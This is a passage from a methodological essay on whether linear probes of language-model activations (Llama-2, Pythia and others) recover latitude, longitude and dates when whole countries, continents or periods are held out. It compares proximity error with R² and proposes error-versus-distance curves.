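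- **Correct the scale.** If all the mountain towns have the same climate, the probe's prediction is 20° plus half the true latitude, so the towns are in the right order. Fitting a slope and an intercept on ten of them would correct the rest. If the activations contained only unrelated regional features, this would not help. A buffer is important here, because towns near a border can inherit the right order from similar towns on the other side.
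- **Vary the number of training countries.** Keep the total number of training places constant, and increase the number of countries they come from. If the score on held-out countries keeps rising, the probe probably lacked variety.
- **Plant a coordinate system.** Add the true coordinates to every place's activations along an artificial direction for each coordinate, with enough noise that these directions alone would give about the same random-split R² as the original probe. If the new probe still fails on held-out countries, the original failure says little about whether the model has shared coordinates.

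Success with planted coordinates makes a lack of data a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a direction added separately may be easier to isolate than one the model learned together with climate and language.

### Plotting error against distance

No single distance can settle whether a probe generalizes. Roberts and colleagues predicted where Douglas firs grow in western North America and tested the predictions with various blocks and buffers of up to 1,500 km. The autocorrelation of the model's errors had practically disappeared by about 220 km, but accuracy kept falling at much greater distances, which a 220 km buffer would have missed. They think the ecological relationships probably change over such distances, for example because of different diseases or competitors.

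It is therefore more informative to plot a probe's error against the distance to the nearest training entity. This takes five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of test places from many countries.
2. For each test place, remove all training places within a radius *r*, refit the probe and predict the test place. Repeat this for several values of *r*.
3. Record the actual distance to the nearest remaining training place, which can be much larger than *r* in sparsely covered areas.
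4. Plot the median error against this distance, with intervals from resampling whole countries.
5. Repeat the procedure after removing the same number of training places at random, to measure the effect of a smaller training set.

Sorting the test places from one block holdout by their distance from the training places would be quicker, but the most remote ones would often be islands or desert towns, which may be hard to predict for other reasons. Using the same test places at every distance avoids this problem.

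The numbers in this table are invented. They show median errors in kilometres for two probes that would look identical under a random split.

| Distance to nearest training place | Probe A | Probe A, same number removed at random | Probe B | Guessing the mean training location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 700 | 700 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 250 km | 710 | 700 | 900 | 5,000 |
| 500 km | 740 | 710 | 1,300 | 5,050 |
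| 1,000 km | 830 | 730 | 2,100 | 5,150 |
| 2,000 km | 1,000 | 780 | 3,300 | 5,400 |

Probe A's error rises by 300 km over the whole range of distances, and the smaller training set accounts for 80 km of that. At the greatest distance, its typical error is half the distance to the nearest training place, so it can't just be giving test places the coordinates of a training place. It could still be averaging the coordinates of several, which may come close to the right answer when a test place lies midway between two training regions and has features of both. Test places with training data on only one side therefore provide stronger evidence that a probe does more than average.

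Probe B depends much more on nearby training places than probe A does. At 2,000 km it still beats guessing the mean, which would be consistent with a few broad features, such as one for each continent. Roberts and colleagues suggest choosing a minimum acceptable performance and finding the distance at which a model no longer reaches it. They call this distance a "forecast horizon". If errors above 1,500 km are unacceptable, probe B's horizon is about 625 km, while probe A stays within the limit at every distance in the table.

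A distance buffer doesn't remove the influence of country features. A second curve, with the test place's whole country also left out of training, shows how much those features matter when the two curves are compared at the same actual distance. If the median error at 600 km is much larger without the country's other places, the probe was relying on country features as well as on proximity.

For dates, the same procedure uses gaps in years, such as 0, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 for historical figures. The headlines cover only about a decade, so gaps of days and months work better there.

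## What probes score on held-out regions and periods

When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the proximity error for places in that country more than doubled on average but was still far better than chance. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, R² fell below zero. Both studies used the 2023 datasets and tested Llama-2-7B, so the difference must come mainly from how they chose the held-out regions and scored the predictions.

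### One country or century at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark held out one block at a time (a country, state, borough, century, decade or year) and trained a probe on the rest. They compared the proximity error for the held-out block with the error for that block's test entities under the ordinary split, then averaged over blocks.

| Dataset | Block | Llama-2-7B: ordinary split → block left out | Llama-2-70B: ordinary split → block left out | Advantage over chance lost, 70B |
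|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.071 → 0.164 | 22% |
| US places | State | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.121 → 0.188 | 18% |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 → 0.473 | 0.262 → 0.433 | 72% |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 → 0.133 | 0.115 → 0.119 | 1% |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.147 → 0.158 | 0.105 → 0.122 | 4% |
| Headlines | Year | 0.258 → 0.264 | 0.182 → 0.200 | 6% |

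The last column divides the rise in error by the gap between the ordinary error and 0.5, the error of random predictions. By this measure, the error rises much more for places than for dates. In New York City, a probe trained without data from a borough does only slightly better than chance there, and a spelling predictor matched the ordinary scores for that dataset. There is therefore little sign that either model contains a map of the city.

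The 70B model's advantage over the 7B model mostly persists on held-out years but nearly disappears on held-out states. On headlines, its error is 0.076 lower under the ordinary split and 0.064 lower when the year is held out of training. On US places, the difference shrinks from 0.023 to 0.004 when the state is held out. Most of the larger model's advantage on US places therefore seems to depend on the probe having training places from the same state.

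#### The right direction but the wrong place

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each held-out country and state next to the true locations and the mean of the training data. The probe tended to put a country in the right direction but not in the right place. They consider this weak evidence that the model has learned location features, while the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that the result doesn't rule out yes-or-no features for regions, because the model could have a hierarchy of such features that don't follow national borders.

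A simple example shows how a hierarchy could produce these plots. Suppose the activations contain one feature for South America, one for each country, and no other information about location. The average position of places in Chile is about 35° south and 71° west, and that of places in the rest of South America is about 15° south and 60° west. If Chile is missing from training, its own feature gets no weight, but the South American feature does. The probe therefore places Chile at the average position for the rest of the continent. If the training mean is at 27° north and 14° east, the direction from there to the predicted position is within 7° of the direction to Chile's average position on a flat map, but the two positions are about 2,500 km apart.

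A probe may also be able to reach the average proximity error of 0.164 with little more than information about the continent. If it put each place at a random spot on the correct continent, its proximity error would be roughly half that continent's share of all places. By Barenholtz's counts, that error would be 0.04 for Africa and 0.15 for each of Europe and the Americas. Predictions on neighbouring continents would raise these figures somewhat, because some would also be closer to the true location than the place's own prediction.

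Evidence from individual neurons depends less on the probe's training coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. Those weights come from the language model's training, so the coordinates can influence which neuron a researcher picks but not how it activates. The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks, which is hard to explain if the model has only unordered labels for periods.

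The neurons for places look more like a hierarchy. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages in which Llama-2-7B's next-word prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten passages were about climate or temperature. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. Climate varies with latitude and Europe is a large region, so both neurons would correlate with location even if neither encoded coordinates. But ten extreme passages are a small sample, and the same neurons may do other things in other passages.

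### Leaving out types of entity

A probe could also score well even if the model represented different kinds of place separately. If towns and lakes had unrelated latitude directions, a probe trained on both could add the two directions together and predict latitude for either. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all entities of one type out of the training data and tested the probe on them. They did this only for types that don't make up most of a dataset, so they never left out towns and other populated places from the world dataset or songs from the artworks dataset.

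| Dataset | Llama-2-70B, ordinary split | Llama-2-70B, type left out | Advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 | 9% |
| US places | 0.173 | 0.203 | 9% |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 | 24% |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0% |
| Artworks | 0.159 | 0.271 | 33% |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 | 21% |

The ordinary errors here are averages over the tested types rather than over countries or periods, which is partly why they differ from those in the first table.

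The world and US results are good evidence that different types of place share most of their location features, but they don't show that these features form a map. When the probe is tested on a Finnish lake, its training data still includes Finnish towns, so a feature for Finland would be enough to put the lake in roughly the right place.

Gurnee and Tegmark name artworks as the main exception and attribute the error to a wrong offset, since rank correlation stayed high. This is plausible because the first few principal components separate the types of entity, so the activations probably contain a direction for books. A probe trained with books can use that direction to correct their average predicted date, but one trained only on songs and films can't learn the correction. Adding a constant to the predictions for books would test the explanation. If the offset is the whole problem, this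 should bring the error down to nearly its ordinary level. Headlines also lose a fifth of their advantage, which the paper doesn't explain.

### Whole continents and long periods

Barenholtz used much larger blocks, five continents and five long periods. The table compares his pooled R² for each target with the score under random five-fold splits of the same entities.

| Activations or vectors | Latitude: random → blocks | Longitude: random → blocks | Death year: random → blocks |
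|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 → −0.52 | 0.55 → −0.89 | 0.50 → −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.94 | 0.43 → −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 → −0.31 | 0.79 → −0.74 | 0.68 → 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 → −0.22 | 0.89 → −0.64 | 0.78 → 0.19 |
| Guessing the training mean (rough estimate) | 0 → −0.35 | 0 → −0.7 | 0 → −0.45 |

Barenholtz concludes that nothing he tested generalizes well to new groups. The last row, which is not from his paper, gives estimates of how far below zero a probe would score if it had learned nothing transferable, and these change his conclusion for dates. The estimates use his block sizes, approximate average positions for the blocks, and variances inferred from his other results, so they could easily be off by 0.1.

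Llama-2-7B's longitude score of −0.64 is about the same as this baseline, and its latitude score is slightly better. Its death-year score is much better, with a squared error a little over half that of predicting the training mean. The death-year probe has therefore learned something that applies to periods outside its training data.

On death year, the Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors nearly match Llama-2-7B under the ordinary split, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82. When whole periods are held out, the entity vectors' R² falls to −0.27 and Llama-2-7B's falls to 0.19. When whole regions are held out, the entity vectors score −0.03 on latitude, better than any language model tested, but −0.68 on longitude. Barenholtz gives no confidence intervals for the block results, and with only five blocks they would be wide.

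#### Errors by continent

The next table gives median errors in degrees, with latitude first.

| Continent left out | Places | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 24.7 / 32.9 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6 / 152.5 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 19.1 / 141.9 |
| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5 / 70.3 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 12.0 / 76.9 |
| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4 / 23.6 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 37.8 / 38.7 |
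| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4 / 147.8 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 61.2 / 168.2 |

Many of the largest errors are close to those from guessing the training mean. If places in the Americas average about 88° west, and those on the other four continents about 58° east, guessing the mean for the Americas would miss by 146° of longitude. The Llama-2-7B probe misses by 152.5°. Similar estimates give 149° of longitude for Oceania and 33° of latitude for Europe, also close to the measured errors. For Asia, guessing the mean would miss by nearly 100° of longitude, but the Llama-2-7B probe misses by 70°, so it captures some of Asia's position to the east.

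Longitude wraparound explains little of this, because correcting for it changes only errors above 180°. The correction would bring Llama-2-7B's median for the Americas below 152.5° only if some errors exceeded 207.5°, which would mean placing Chicago beyond 120° east, in eastern China or farther east. The correction matters more for Pythia in Oceania, but most of those predictions would still be on the wrong side of the world.

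#### Errors by period

The median errors for historical figures are in years. The last column is again a rough estimate that assumes the average death year in the dataset is between 1400 and 1425.

| Death years left out | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe | Guessing the training mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC–1150 | 509 | 538 | 644 | 700–1,000 |
| 1151–1385 | 133 | 191 | 174 | 165–195 |
| 1386–1599 | 108 | 137 | 156 | 85–115 |
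| 1600–1814 | 97 | 133 | 183 | 350–385 |
| 1815–2021 | 337 | 328 | 398 | 615–645 |

Llama-2-7B's median error of 108 years for the held-out period 1386–1599 is weak evidence of generalization, even though it is close to the 101 years under random splits. The period lies close to the training mean, so guessing the mean would do about as well. The result for 1600–1814 is much better evidence, because guessing the mean would miss by more than three times as much as the probe does. GloVe also beats guessing there, so ordinary word associations provide some of the chronological order. People who died around 1700 plausibly share vocabulary with those who died a century earlier and a century later, and a linear probe would then place them in between.

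The errors are much larger in the earliest and latest periods, which require extrapolation, but they are still well below those from guessing.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Holding out a country differs from holding out a continent mainly in what remains in the training data. With Chile held out, the probe can still learn from the rest of South America which coordinates go with South American features. If all of the Americas are held out, those features get no weight, and the predictions of a probe that depends on them fall back towards the training mean. A hierarchy of regional features would therefore produce both the roughly correct directions for held-out countries and the failures for held-out continents.

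However, the continent results can't establish that the model has only such a hierarchy. The activations might contain shared coordinates that the probe can't isolate because the other four continents aren't varied enough.

Held-out countries and centuries are small compared with the probe's ordinary errors. In a round country of 100,000 km², about the size of South Korea, places are on average 60 km from the border, while Llama-2-7B's median error under the ordinary split is about 760 km. Deaths spread evenly over a held-out century are on average 25 years from the nearest training period, while the median error under the ordinary split is 95 years. The training data therefore still includes close neighbours of the held-out places and deaths, unless the country is remote or an island.

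Places still lose much more than dates. This fits the lower-than-expected correlations within countries, which had no counterpart within centuries.

#### What proximity error hides

The choice of metric also makes the country and century results look milder. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, fitted ridge probes to predict where photographs of landmarks were taken. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the median error was 753 km in Europe and 3,965 km in South America, yet the median proximity error was 0.201 in Europe and only 0.025 in South America. About two thirds of the sampled photographs were European, so when a prediction in Europe is off by a modest distance, many other predictions fall closer to the true location. Few do in South America, even when the error is much larger.

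The world places are less concentrated in Europe, but Gurnee and Tegmark's average gives every country equal weight, including those with few places nearby. Distance error could increase greatly in those countries and barely raise the average. The same applies to their centuries. About 21 of the 30 centuries fall in Barenholtz's earliest period, which contains only a fifth of the people, so when a prediction there misses by several hundred years, only a few per cent of the other predictions may be closer to the true date.

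Probes tested on held-out continents would also score badly on proximity error. If a probe puts Chicago in the Arabian Sea, most of its predictions for other places are closer to Chicago, so the proximity error is worse than chance. Probes tested on held-out countries would probably have a positive pooled R², because an error of one or two thousand kilometres is small compared with the spread of places around the world. These are guesses, because neither study reports both metrics for both kinds of block.

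A lower score on new data can also mean that the data contains less information about the target. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new mix of studies, a probe's R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score possible from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of the available information as before. A difference in available information can't explain much of the fall on held-out countries or continents, because those comparisons use the same or similar entities from each block. But it is a reason to be cautious when comparing blocks with each other, since names in Africa and Europe may differ in how much they reveal about the target.

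### What holds in both studies

Probes for places rely more on training data from the same region than probes for dates rely on training data from the same period. This finding doesn't depend on the block size or the metric. It holds for all three Llama-2 models when the held-out blocks are countries and centuries, and for Llama-2-7B and Pythia when they are continents and long periods.

Both studies also show that much of a region's position on the probe's map comes from the training coordinates. A probe trained without a region's coordinates misplaces countries and almost completely fails to locate continents.

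The activations must contain more information about dates than unordered labels for centuries or longer periods. A probe with only such labels would predict the training mean for a held-out period, and the Llama-2 probes do much better than that overall. It is still unclear whether this reflects a timeline or gradually changing vocabulary.

The probes seem to give useful information about the location of unfamiliar places when a country is held out but its neighbours remain in training, and almost none when a continent is held out. Barenholtz notes that models larger than Llama-2-7B might generalize better, but the country and state results give little reason to expect this, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

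### Newer models

No published test seems to hold out countries or periods when probing a recent language model for place or date. Godey and colleagues covered many more models than the 2023 paper but kept its 20% test split. Locatelli and colleagues tested newer vision-language models. R² reached 0.88 for landmark photographs when they asked a Qwen2.5-VL model to guess the coordinates. They limited the number of photographs from each small area but scored the probes with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, so the training data could still include landmarks close to those in the test fold. Balcells and colleagues held out continuous stretches and whole sequences for recent models, but their probes predicted the hidden states of artificial processes.

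Chu and colleagues studied spatial generalization after tuning GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on about 180,000 pairs of locations and descriptions for each city. Before this tuning, the descriptions that GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 generated for known locations matched the real ones less well than descriptions drawn at random from the training data. The results after tuning therefore mainly show what the models learned from it.

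They then tested how well the models described locations in grid cells missing from the tuning data. In Los Angeles, GPT-OSS scored 0.552 for similarity to the real descriptions with a continuous encoding of position and 0.533 with written coordinates, while copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521. Copying became much worse beyond about 200 metres, while the tuned models' scores declined more slowly. This suggests that the models learned more than the descriptions of neighbouring locations, but only across gaps of a few hundred metres.

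Chu and colleagues also fitted probes for latitude and longitude, but they split the data from the training region at random. So even for these tuned models, the probe scores don't show whether the coordinates would extend to an unfamiliar part of the city.
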